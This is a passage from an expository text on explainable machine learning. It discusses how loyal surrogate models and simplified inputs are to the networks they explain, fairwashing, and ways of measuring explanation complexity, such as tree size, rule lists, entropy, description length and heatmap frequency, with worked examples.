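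Two years later, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) put deep networks in the main experiments of *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* and reached higher fidelity. For every original model and fairness measure they compared, their logistic regression surrogates were less than half as unfair as the originals, with fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. Fidelity was similar for people outside the group used to fit the surrogate, and for other black-box models trained on the same task. An auditor therefore can't count on a drop in fidelity to expose the manipulation.

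Fairwashing reduces fidelity so little because, as in the earlier loan example, a few disagreements within one group can remove much of the gap. The deep network's gap on the census data was 16 points. If the two groups were equally large, a surrogate could halve that gap by disagreeing with the network on 8% of one group, and overall fidelity would still be 96%.

Fidelity would then be 100% for one group and 92% for the other, so comparing fidelity across groups is a possible test. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls this comparison a possible warning sign, but adds that any imperfect surrogate shows some difference and that no method can rule out fairwashing in general. The comparison also cannot detect a surrogate that swaps one feature for another perfectly correlated with it, because fidelity is then 100% in every group.

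### Matching the network and missing the data

*Faithful to What?*, by Jackson Eshbaugh, found that even an honest surrogate can match a network closely and still predict the data poorly. The paper's networks predict a number instead of a class, so fidelity is the R² between the surrogate's predictions and the network's. On medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

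If the network had predicted the true average cost for every kind of person, the two linear models would have been almost identical, because least squares fits the same line to the averages as to the individual costs. The surrogate probably falls short because it copied the network's errors.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and among the top 10% of incomes, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller at the top.

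Suppose a two-class network is right 90% of the time and a tree trained directly on the data is right 87% of the time. A surrogate with a loyalty of 0.95 can have any accuracy from 85% to 95%, depending on whether it disagrees with the network where the network is right or wrong. The 5% of inputs on which they disagree could account for the network's whole advantage over the tree.

### Agreement on new kinds of input

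In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether agreement carries over to inputs unlike those in the sample. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets and measured how well the models predicted the correct closing bracket. They then simplified one attention layer, the part that determines which earlier brackets influence the prediction. The layer does this by comparing vectors, which they compressed to as few as four dimensions.

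On sequences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training, the simplified and original models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made a different prediction. This happened even though the simplified models were copies of the original with a single part changed, and so shared much more of its mechanism than a decision tree would.

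Studying a simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate how well the original performs. A different simplification, which let the layer draw on only one earlier position, did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

### Simplified inputs unlike the training data

Marti-Perez and colleagues trained their networks on the original time series and then gave them simplified versions made of straight line segments. On the GunPointOldVersusYoung dataset, where each series has 150 measurements, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker simplifications needed only two segments on average to reach 95% loyalty. The training data probably contained nothing like two straight lines, and training does little to control a network's output on inputs far from that data.

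The class may depend on something coarse that two lines can preserve, such as the height and position of a peak. But the class may also stay the same by accident, because the lines trigger a response that plays no part when the network classifies real recordings. High kappa loyalty rules out the simplest accident, in which every odd-looking series gets the same class, and kappa loyalty was high on this dataset at almost every level of detail. It cannot rule out an accident that varies with the class. For instance, the network might respond to the sharp corner where two lines meet, and the angle of that corner might differ between classes even though real recordings have no such corner.

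An unchanged class is also weak evidence when the network is extremely confident in all its predictions. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that removing even important features then barely changes the output.

An image classifier can remain accurate on inputs that people can barely recognize. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took small photographs in ten classes and blanked out 95% of the pixels, using a search that kept the pixels most important to the network's confidence in its prediction. One type of network was 94.8% accurate on these remnants, compared with 95.2% on whole images, and was slightly more confident on the remnants. Four people who tried to classify such remnants were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.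 Loyalty would be high in this case, even though a person would learn almost nothing from the remnants.

Carter and colleagues then gave one network's remnants to others trained on the same whole images. Accuracy fell to between 25.8% and 29.2%, even for another network of the same type, so much of what the remnants preserved was specific to the network used in the search. However, new networks trained only on remnants did about as well on unseen remnants as ordinary networks do on whole images. The researchers concluded that the surviving pixels carry real statistical signals. This is plausible, but the search was guided by the first network's predicted class, so the arrangement of the surviving pixels may itself have indicated the class.

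Straight-line simplification is less exposed to this problem. The four algorithms that Marti-Perez and colleagues compared do not use the classifier, so they do not search for odd inputs that happen to keep the class. The earlier method by Telle and colleagues accepts only simplifications with the original class, so it is more likely to select such inputs. Checking that the class survives small changes to the simplified series partly addresses this. Another check, borrowed from the image experiments, would be to train several networks on the original series and see whether they give the simplified ones the same class. Agreement would make it less likely that the class was kept by accident, while disagreement would suggest that the simplification depends on quirks of one network.

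### Whether an imperfect explanation is useful

Rudin draws a much harsher conclusion about surrogates in general: "Explanations must be wrong." A surrogate that matched the original model completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original. Any surrogate worth having alongside the original must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a reader who doesn't know when it is wrong cannot trust the explanation or the model behind it. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises using a readable model from the start.

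The first part of the argument is sound if "equal" means equal in outputs. A small tree that matched a network on every possible input could replace the network. The step from "sometimes wrong" to "not to be trusted" is weaker. Suppose a network approves 70% of loan applications, and a surrogate matches it on 95% of a large sample of recent ones. If new applications resemble the recent ones, always guessing "approve" will predict the network's decision correctly 70% of the time, and using the surrogate will do so 95% of the time. The surrogate is then useful for planning, even if its explanation would be unacceptable as the stated reason for a rejection.

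How much error is tolerable, and of which kind, depends on the task. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs every suggested change to work, with a scientist looking for protein interactions, who can rule out false leads but may never recover a missed interaction. Marti-Perez and colleagues let the user choose a loyalty level, such as 90%, and their experimental tool then looks for the least detailed simplifications that reach it on average.

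The reader can also often find out whether a particular person is in the tenth that the surrogate gets wrong. Anyone with access to the network can run it on that person's input and compare its class with the surrogate's.

Agreement in predictions does not establish whether the surrogate gives the right reasons for them, and Rudin's objection is strongest on this point. Rudin accepts that surrogates can be useful as "summaries of predictions" and objects mainly to calling them explanations. A surrogate with a fidelity of 1 would match every prediction of the original model, but it could still give race as the reason for decisions that the original based on age and criminal history.

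## Measuring the complexity of an explanation

A surrogate that matches the network on every input is still no help to a person who cannot follow it. Subhash and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort it takes to understand, but they find that the formulas in use come down to size of one kind or another. A program can compute size without asking anybody. What it should count depends on the form of the explanation:

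| Explanation | Usual counts |
|---|---|
| Simplified time series | Kept points, or segments |
| Decision tree | Depth (the most questions on any path), leaves, or all nodes (questions plus leaves) |
| Rules | Number of rules, conditions in the longest rule, or conditions in all the rules together |
| Linear model | Non-zero weights |
| Feature attribution | Features with a score above some threshold, or the entropy of the scores |

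An online catalogue from DFKI, a German AI research centre, also lists the number of examples as a measure of complexity for example-based explanations, and the number of words for written ones.

The choice of count can change how two explanations of the same form compare in complexity. A tree that splits off one leaf at every question can have 10 leaves and a depth of 9, while a balanced tree can have 16 leaves and a depth of 4. A set of two rules with five conditions each has fewer rules than a set of ten rules with one condition each, but the same total number of conditions.

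Feature attributions often give every feature some score, so counting the non-zero ones may just return the number of features. Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread. If a_i is the score of feature i, its share of the total is p_i = |a_i| / Σ|a_j|, and

entropy = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

Entropy is 0 if one feature has a share of 1, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, if K features have equal shares. Four equal scores give 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. By this measure, a shorter list can count as more complex than a longer one. A list of two features with equal shares has an entropy of 0.69, while a list of ten features, one with a share of 0.91 and nine with 0.01 each, has 0.50. This ranking makes sense only if readers skip the nine small scores.

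Subhash and colleagues also describe "effective complexity", the smallest number of highest-scoring features that must be held fixed to keep the expected change in the network's output below a chosen tolerance while the other features vary. It therefore depends on the network as well as the explanation, and measures complexity at one fixed level of faithfulness.

### Segments and kept points

For a set P of time series with n measurements each, Marti-Perez and colleagues define

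complexity = (1/|P|) × Σ (s(x) + 1) / n,

where s(x) is the number of segments in the simplified version of x. A simplification with s segments keeps s + 1 points, so this is the average share of points kept. It runs from 2/n, when every series becomes a single straight line, to 1, when the algorithm drops nothing. The series described earlier, with 24 time steps and four segments, has a complexity of (4 + 1)/24, or about 0.21. The lowest possible value for a series of that length is 2/24, or about 0.08.

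Dividing by n makes sense for comparing algorithms on one dataset, but across datasets the same value can correspond to very different simplifications. On SmoothSubspace, where each series has 15 measurements, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker simplifications reached 80% loyalty with an average of two segments, a complexity of 0.20. On Adiac, where each series has 176 measurements, another of the four algorithms needed 34 segments for 95% loyalty, also a complexity of 0.20. A reader would find two segments much easier to understand than 34. Marti-Perez and colleagues partly allow for this by marking on their charts where ten segments would fall for each series length.

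Even the number of segments depends on a convention. The Bottom-Up algorithm merges neighbouring points into stretches and replaces each stretch with a line. Consecutive stretches are one time step apart, so joining them takes another short line. If these joining lines count, s stretches give 2s − 1 segments, so five stretches give nine. Someone looking at the picture might well see five lines with jumps between them. Marti-Perez and colleagues counted the joining lines to treat all four algorithms alike, and they attribute Bottom-Up's poor results to this choice.

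### The whole explanation and the part used for one prediction

A decision tree with 32 leaves and a depth of 5 contains 31 questions and 63 nodes, but classifying one case takes at most five questions. Which number matters depends on the reader. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree ever uses race has to check all 31 questions, while a rejected applicant needs only the five on one path. *Unifying VXAI* and similar reviews list both kinds of count. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats a tree's depth as the upper limit on its "local complexity", just as the number of conditions limits the complexity of a single rule.

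The path can also be longer than the reason for the prediction. Suppose a tree first tests whether an applicant's income is high and approves if so. If not, it tests whether the applicant has a guarantor, and approves only if so. The path for an applicant with a low income and a guarantor includes both tests, but a guarantor is enough for approval at any income, so the income test is redundant on that path. No smaller tree could express this policy. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that even optimal trees can contain such redundant tests, and reports that in practice they can far outnumber the necessary tests on a path.

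In a rule list, the order of the rules affects how much a reader needs. Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, show a list that sorts 101 animals into seven classes. It checks in turn whether the animal has no backbone, does not breathe, has feathers or gives no milk, and it predicts "mammal" if none of these is true. The whole list has four conditions. Eighteen animals stop at the first condition, 14 at the second, 20 at the third and 8 at the fourth, while the 41 mammals fail all four. The average number of conditions checked is

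(18 × 1 + 14 × 2 + 20 × 3 + 8 × 4 + 41 × 4) / 101 = 3.0.

If the list began with "gives milk, so mammal" and put reptiles and amphibians last, it would still have four conditions, but the average would fall to 2.3. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) suggests this average as a "more honest measure" for ordered lists.

Researchers disagree about whether to count the failed conditions. Dedja, Nakano and colleagues (2022), in *BELLATREX*, a method that explains random forests with a few rules, count only the rule that applies, or every rule if the final "else" applies. Counted this way, the original animal list averages 2.2 conditions instead of 3.0. This works for the lists they have in mind, whose rules do not overlap. In the animal list, however, the fourth rule on its own would classify an animal as a reptile or an amphibian because it gives no milk, which is also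 true of every bird.

*Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) counts the earlier rules in a list as part of the explanation, because the reader has to know why none of them applied. The paper compares rule lists with rule sets, where order does not matter and any rule that applies is a sufficient explanation. Its "perfect" models had to classify every training example correctly, while its "sparse" models could make errors to be shorter. The table gives average sizes in literals, which are roughly the individual conditions.

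| Model | Whole model | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rule list | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Perfect rule set | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| Sparse rule list | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Sparse rule set | 6.9 | 3.4 |

For perfect models, the list is less than half the size of the set, but explaining one prediction takes about twice as many literals. Sparse lists are smaller in total and need fewer literals per explanation, since there are hardly any earlier rules to include. Each method's average for sparse models covers only the datasets it solved, so small differences between the averages mean little.

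Readers can also study some models in pieces. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) describes models with about 1,000 rules or more, too many to read as a list. The rules belong to 45 to 703 smaller submodels, depending on the dataset, and each submodel is a function of one variable that a person can plot. The rule count does not reflect this structure. But each prediction combines all the submodels, so a person who understood every plot still might not be able to work out what the model predicts.

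### Decision complexity

The counts so far do not determine whether a tree with ten leaves is simpler than a linear model with six weights. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, avoid the question by comparing complexity only within a model family, counting non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees.

In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) proposed "decision complexity" to compare their trees with other kinds of classifier. They define it as the smallest number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction for a new input. They count all the nodes in a tree, the nodes of all the trees in a random forest, and the connections in a neural network. For a linear model, decision complexity is the number of features, plus one if the model has a constant term. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which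 compares a new input with every training example, it is the size of the training set. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) adopted the measure, also to compare different kinds of model.

The values for trees describe the whole model, although the definition seems to measure what one prediction needs. A tree with 32 leaves scores 63, but a single prediction passes through only six nodes, five questions and a leaf. A linear model with 60 features and a constant scores 61, so it counts as slightly simpler than the tree. Few people would find it simpler to use by hand, since each prediction takes 60 multiplications. Jo and colleagues also count every feature of a linear model, whatever its weight. If 57 of the 60 weights were zero, the model would still score 61, even though "the smallest number of parameters needed" would seem to be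 four, the three remaining weights and the constant.

### Description length

Trees, rules and formulas can all be written as computer programs, so one way to measure their complexity is by the length of the program. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the explanation's output for every input. This measure does not depend on how the explanation is written. For example, a tree with two identical branches is no more complex than the smaller tree that gives the same outputs.

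No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another if a translator is added to it, so changing languages can change the complexity of any explanation by at most about the length of the translator. Rao points out that this difference becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but explanations are supposed to be short. If the translator takes 2,000 bits and two surrogates take 300 and 500, this bound does not rule out the opposite ranking in the other language.

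In practice, researchers choose a code and count the bits it uses. The minimum description length principle, as *Seqret* (2025) sets it out, selects the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data once the model is known. Proença and van Leeuwen used a version of this principle to find their animal list, so they did not have to set a penalty for length by hand. If D consists of a network's predictions, L(M) measures the surrogate's complexity, while L(D | M) measures how much the surrogate leaves unexplained.

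The choice of encoding can determine which explanation is simpler. Suppose there are 16 features, so naming one takes 4 bits, and each threshold takes 8 bits. A decision tree also needs one bit per node to mark it as a question or a leaf, and one bit per leaf for the class. A tree with six leaves has 11 nodes, five of them questions, and takes 11 + 5 × 12 + 6 = 77 bits. A linear model with five non-zero weights of 8 bits each, an 8-bit constant and 4 bits for the number of weights takes 5 × 12 + 8 + 4 = 72 bits, so it is simpler than the tree. With 16-bit weights and a 16-bit constant, it takes 120 bits and is more complex than the tree, although the extra precision may never change a prediction. The DFKI catalogue lists a cruder measure that works for any explanation, its file size in bytes, which also depends on the file format.

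A shorter description isn't always easier to understand, although Rao says that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function. Suppose a lender's decisions depend only on which of 1,000 numbered postal districts an applicant lives in. A table of the 1,000 decisions would explain them. If they follow no pattern, the table takes about 1,000 bits, but a reader can find any decision by looking up one row. Now suppose a second lender raises the district's number to the tenth power, divides by 97 and approves the applicant if the remainder is even. A programmer can write this rule in 15 characters, or 120 bits, but most people would rather have a table of the decisions.

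### Operations needed to run the model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) count the operations a model performs to make a single prediction. They modified the code of decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks to record every arithmetic and true-or-false operation as the model ran. A tree uses three operations at each question, to read a value, check whether it has reached a leaf, and choose a branch, and two more at the end. In their example tree, one input reached a leaf after five questions and took 17 operations, while another needed ten questions and took 32.

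This count is specific to each input, and it distinguishes the five-question path from the 60-feature linear model, which was simpler by decision complexity. It does not depend on the rest of the tree, so it does not help the auditor who has to read every branch.

The count also treats all operations as equally hard. A linear model with five weights and a constant takes 22 operations: 11 to read the inputs and parameters, five multiplications, five additions and a comparison. The ten-question path takes 32, yet someone without a calculator could probably answer ten questions like "Is a below −64?" before finishing a few products like 147 × −0.26. We could count multiplication as more than one operation, but choosing how many would take an experiment, and the right number would depend on whether the person had a calculator.

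### The graininess of a heatmap

Explanations of image classifiers are often heatmaps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. Entropy is a poor measure of a heatmap's complexity because it ignores the position of the scores. A heatmap with its high scores gathered in one patch has the same entropy as one with the same scores scattered over the whole image.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure how grainy the heatmap is. A Fourier transform splits it into waves, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. If S(ω) is the share of the heatmap's power in waves of frequency ω, the expected frequency is

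EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω.

Broad, smooth patches give a low EF, and fine speckle gives a high one.

The simplest heatmap is the raw gradient, which records how much the output f(x) would change if each pixel changed very slightly. It usually looks speckled. Other methods smooth it, for example by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that a smoothed heatmap describes a smoother function, f̃, in place of the network. This f̃ is a surrogate that nobody trains or looks at. They define the "explanation gap" as the total squared difference between the two gradients over the data:

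gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

Because f̃ is usually unavailable, the gap is estimated from the change in expected frequency (EF), ΔEF = |EF of the raw gradient − EF of the heatmap|. Both the gap and ΔEF are zero by definition for the raw gradient.

They averaged these quantities over 1,000 images. The table gives some of the results, multiplied by 10,000, for two versions of a network trained on a small set of photographs. One used ReLU, a common function in neural networks that has a sharp corner at zero, and the other used a rounded form of ReLU.

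| Heatmap | EF, ReLU | ΔEF, ReLU | EF, rounded | ΔEF, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

SmoothGrad and GradCAM (which builds its heatmap from part of the network) cut the expected frequency by about a quarter in networks with ReLU, but they also had the largest gaps. Rounding off ReLU's corner nearly halved the raw gradient's expected frequency with no gap. On four image datasets, expected frequency rose as the rounded function came closer to ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the speckle reflects sharp changes in the network's own output and is not just noise. Rounding off the corner is useful to a developer who has yet to train the network, but not to someone who has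 to explain an existing one, because the rounded version is a different network.

For two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, GradCAM had the largest ΔEF of the methods tested. Its ΔEF was 0.130 for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 0.041 for a vision transformer, on which no other method exceeded 0.003.

Expected frequency can rank a heatmap as simpler than another that is easier for a reader to understand. A blur over an entire photograph counts as simpler than a thin, sharp outline around a dog because the outline contains many more high frequencies. Yet a reader can see at a glance from the outline what the network responded to.

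A small ΔEF is also weak evidence of a small gap, because the spectrum leaves out position. If a method moved the whole pattern from the dog to the grass beside it, the expected frequency would stay the same and ΔEF would be zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues regard leaving out position as an advantage. Neither expected frequency nor ΔEF measures loyalty, since neither compares predicted classes.

### Dependence on the chosen vocabulary

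Every count takes some set of building blocks for granted. Suppose a network approves an applicant whenever two scores, each a whole number from 1 to 20, add up to more than 20. A rule list that may only compare each score with a threshold has to say:

- if the first score is at least 1 and the second at least 20, approve;
- if the first is at least 2 and the second at least 19, approve;

and so on, down to a first score of at least 20 and a second of at least 1. That makes 20 rules, and no shorter list of approval rules of this kind would do. Any rule that covered two of the borderline cases, such as (5, 16) and (6, 15), would also cover (5, 15), which the network rejects. A tree with the same restriction needs at least 39 leaves. If the list may use the total score as a feature, one rule with one condition is enough. The network and the loyalty are the same in both cases, and only the vocabulary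 has changed.

Counting straight segments also measures complexity relative to a chosen vocabulary. A regular wave with ten peaks and ten troughs takes about 20 segments even in a rough approximation, though a person sees one repeating shape.

A derived feature simplifies an explanation only if the reader understands it. Most people know what a total is, but a ratio of two laboratory measurements may need its own explanation, which the rule count leaves out. Subhash and colleagues list other counts, including the number of "cognitive chunks", the distinct concepts that an explanation uses. This measure counts each concept once, however often it appears, but gives unfamiliar concepts the same weight as familiar ones.

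If a surrogate can use any feature, every classifier has a trivial explanation. For example, a surrogate for a two-class network could use the network's own predicted probability of class A as a feature. The rule "if this probability is above 0.5, predict A, otherwise B" has one condition and perfect loyalty, but it explains nothing about how the network classifies. Two surrogates should therefore be compared by size only if both are limited to the same list of features, fixed in advance.

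*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) also has the user weight each permitted feature or test by how desirable it is in an explanation. The score then rewards small trees and trees built from tests the user prefers. A doctor and a software engineer who set different weights could rank the same two trees in opposite orders.

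## Whether a simpler explanation must be less loyal

On the ECG200 heartbeats, twelve segments kept the network's class more often than three did. This might suggest that simplifying an explanation always makes it less loyal, and there is a short argument for this in the case of surrogate models. Let G_k be the set of all surrogates of size at most k, for example all decision trees with at most k leaves.

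1. G_k contains only some of the possible functions from inputs to classes.
2. The original classifier f is not among them, so every surrogate in G_k differs from f on some possible input.
3. For every surrogate in G_k, the test inputs include at least one on which it differs from f.
4. Therefore the best loyalty that a surrogate of size k can reach on the test inputs is below 1.

The argument is valid, but the third premise can fail even when the second is true. A small tree may differ from the network only on inputs that never occur in practice, such as applicants aged 19 with 30 years of employment. The test set may also be too small. A tree with 100 leaves can match any classifier on 100 distinct test inputs by giving each input its own leaf.

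The conclusion is also weak, because the premises do not determine whether "below 1" means 0.5 or 0.9999. The value depends on the function the network computes and on how often each kind of input occurs.

### The best surrogate and the one an algorithm finds

L(k) is the highest loyalty that any surrogate in G_k reaches. If every surrogate allowed at size k is also allowed at size k + 1, L(k) cannot fall as k grows. Rao proves the equivalent result for explanations whose complexity is measured by program length.

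Trees with at most k leaves meet this condition, but some other families do not. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network switches from class A to class B at 0.5. In one such family, each surrogate cuts the range into exactly k equal intervals and assigns one class to each. With two intervals, a surrogate can match the network everywhere, so the best loyalty is 1. With three, the middle interval straddles 0.5 and the best loyalty drops to 0.83, but with four it is 1 again.

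The loyalty of the surrogate someone builds can fall even when L(k) never does. Most tree-growing algorithms are greedy: they pick the question that looks best on the training inputs, then the next best, and never revise a choice. Suppose the network returns B only between 0.50 and 0.52, and the algorithm has three training inputs, at 0.30, 0.51 and 0.90, which the network puts in A, B and A. A tree with one leaf predicts A everywhere and has a loyalty of 0.98 over the whole range. If the algorithm cuts halfway between neighbouring training inputs, its tree with three leaves predicts B from 0.405 to 0.705. Agreement on the training inputs rises from two out of three to all three, but loyalty over the whole range falls to 0.72. The best tree with three leaves would cut at 0.50 and 0.52 and have a loyalty of 1.

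If measured loyalty drops as the complexity limit rises, the algorithm has missed a better surrogate, since the smaller one was still available. The drop is therefore not a counterexample to the argument.

### Parity and a network that uses one feature

Parity is the worst case for small trees. Suppose each input has d bits, all combinations are equally likely, and the network returns 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. Each question in the tree tests one bit.

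In any tree of depth less than d, the path to each leaf leaves at least one bit unread. The inputs that reach the leaf can therefore be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that bit. The tree gives both the same class, but the network gives them different classes, so the tree is right about exactly one of the two. This holds for every pair at every leaf, so the tree agrees with the network on exactly half of all inputs.

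With 20 bits, a tree of depth 19 can have 524,288 leaves and still have a loyalty of 0.5 and a kappa loyalty of 0, no better than a single leaf. One more level brings loyalty to 1, with 1,048,576 leaves. If we count leaves instead of depth, loyalty rises gradually. A leaf at depth d contains a single input, which the tree can get right, so the best loyalty of a tree with m such leaves is

1/2 + m / 2^(d+1).

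For 20 bits, a thousand leaves at full depth raise loyalty by only 0.0005.

A small neural network can compute parity. If s is the number of ones and relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the sum

relu(s) − 2 relu(s − 1) + 2 relu(s − 2) − …

with d terms is 1 for odd s and 0 for even s. Twenty units in one layer therefore do what takes a tree over a million leaves. The tree's size comes from its vocabulary. If a question could ask whether the number of ones is odd, two leaves would be enough.

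At the other extreme, suppose a network with millions of parameters returns 1 exactly when the first bit is 1. A two-leaf tree that asks about the first bit then has a loyalty of 1, and adding leaves can't improve it. The second premise of the argument is false here, because f belongs to the class of trees with two leaves. A network with many parameters can still compute a function this simple, since its parts can cancel out or duplicate each other.

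If that network is changed to return the opposite class whenever the next ten bits are all 1, the tree with one question no longer matches it everywhere, but a tree with 22 leaves can. The exception covers only one input in 1,024, so the small tree still has a loyalty of 0.999. Simplicity does reduce loyalty in this case, but few people would accept 20 more leaves to gain a tenth of a percentage point, unless the exception covered the people they cared about.

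### Why simplified inputs are different

The argument limits what a small surrogate can compute. A simplified input A(x) goes to the original network, so we compare f(x) with f(A(x)), which still uses all of f. Even if A is very crude, f(A(x)) can equal f(x) for every x. For example, if a network classifies a heartbeat only by whether its first measurement is above some level, replacing the heartbeat with a straight line from its first measurement to its last never changes the class.

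Parity shows how different the two cases are. Suppose a simplification keeps some bits and sets the rest to 0. If it always keeps the same bits and drops at least one, loyalty is 0.5, as for the small trees. If it can instead query the network and choose different bits for each input, it can keep a single 1 when the number of ones is odd and nothing when the number is even. The simplified input then always has the same parity as the original, so loyalty is 1 with at most one bit kept. Nobody could learn the parity rule from these examples, though, because they look as if the network only checks whether the input contains a 1.

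Simplified inputs, unlike surrogates, are guaranteed a loyalty of exactly 1 at full detail, because A(x) is then x itself. Below full detail, adding detail can reduce loyalty. Suppose a series has the values 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, and a network returns class B if the values add up to more than 10 and class A otherwise. The original series adds up to 6, so its class is A.

| Kept points (times) | Simplified series | Sum | Class |
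|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | A |
| 0, 1, 4 | 0, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 12 | B |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | A |

Ramer–Douglas–Peucker would add the points in this order because it keeps whichever point lies farthest from the current line. Keeping the peak without the drop after it produces a wide triangle that is not in the original. Measured curves for time series are also uneven, so the trade-off for simplified inputs should be measured separately on each dataset.

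### Limits from program length

Rao's "complexity gap theorem" restates the argument about surrogates in terms of Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If K(g) for a surrogate g is smaller than K(f) for the classifier f by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. If g matched f everywhere, the short program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer.

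A surrogate can satisfy the theorem and still be almost perfectly loyal. With 20-bit inputs, a surrogate that differs from the network on one input out of 1,048,576 satisfies the theorem and has a loyalty of 0.999999. Rao's error bound for simpler explanations in general has the same limitation, because its proof covers only the worst-case error, which for a classifier is the same whether the two models differ on one input or on all of them.

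Rao also claims that every explanation simpler than f must have an average error above zero over a distribution of inputs. This is false if the distribution leaves some inputs out. Suppose a network returns A on every input that occurs and follows a long, patternless table on the rest. A surrogate that always returns A is much simpler and has a loyalty of 1. The attempted proof fails because it treats the corrections for the missing inputs as taking almost no bits to describe. The conclusion follows only if the test inputs include some on which f and g differ.

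Random functions give a stronger limit. Suppose a coin toss decides the network's class for each of the 2^n possible n-bit inputs. Rao's proof shows that, for almost every such function, an explanation that agrees with it on more than 75% of inputs must be at least about 18% as long as the full table of 2^n bits. For 20-bit inputs, that is about 189,000 bits, far more than anyone would read. Rao claims that the explanation can't be noticeably shorter than the full table, but this is too strong. A program that copies 60% of the table and answers 0 elsewhere is right on all of the copied part and about half of the rest, or 80% in total.

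Trained networks, however, are not random functions. People train them on data with patterns, and a network that had learned only a patternless table would be useless on new inputs. Small trees can also approximate a function poorly when it isn't random, as they do with parity. A program of a few lines can compute parity exactly, so there is almost no trade-off between simplicity and loyalty if we measure simplicity by program length.

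Another of Rao's results covers functions whose numerical output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Such a function can be explained to within an error of δ by dividing the input space into a grid with L√d / (2δ) cells along each of its d sides, rounded up, and giving each cell one value. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two features take 64 cells and ten features take about 1.1 trillion. But this shows only that so many cells are enough, not that they are necessary. If the function depends on just one of the ten features, five intervals along that feature are enough. Rao's claim of a matching lower bound for every such function can't be right, because a constant function meets the condition and a single cell explains it perfectly.

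Rao also suggests that added complexity brings diminishing returns, and supports this with a theorem that beyond some threshold, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the bit before it. The theorem is true but nearly trivial, because the threshold can be the complexity of f itself, where the error has already reached zero and stays there. Below that threshold, returns need not diminish. For example, when trees imitate parity, only the last level of depth reduces the error.

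Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the difficulty of the task. They prove that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, a system that performs well, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that a fixed program can compute the system's output probabilities from the explanation, as precisely as anyone likes. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

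(log-perplexity) + (length of the explanation) ≥ average of C(Y | X).

Log-perplexity is low when the system gives high probability to the right outputs, and C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output Y from the input X. The inequality holds because a complete explanation lets us compute the system's probabilities, and we can use these to encode Y briefly if the system predicts it well. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce Y from X, so their combined length can't be much less than C(Y | X).

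This inequality can substantially constrain systems that produce long texts or images, but it barely constrains classifiers. With two classes, one bit specifies the right output, so C(Y | X) is at most about one bit plus a constant. With 1,000 classes, the limit is about ten bits. Ten bits is very little, so the inequality allows classifiers, such as the network that uses one feature, to have short and completely faithful explanations.

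Suzuki and Wang advise designing regulation on the premise that explanations are never completely faithful, and Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Both positions are sensible defaults for large generative systems. For a particular classifier, it would be better to measure the best loyalty found at each explanation size than to assume that a short explanation can't be loyal.

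### The cost of finding a short explanation

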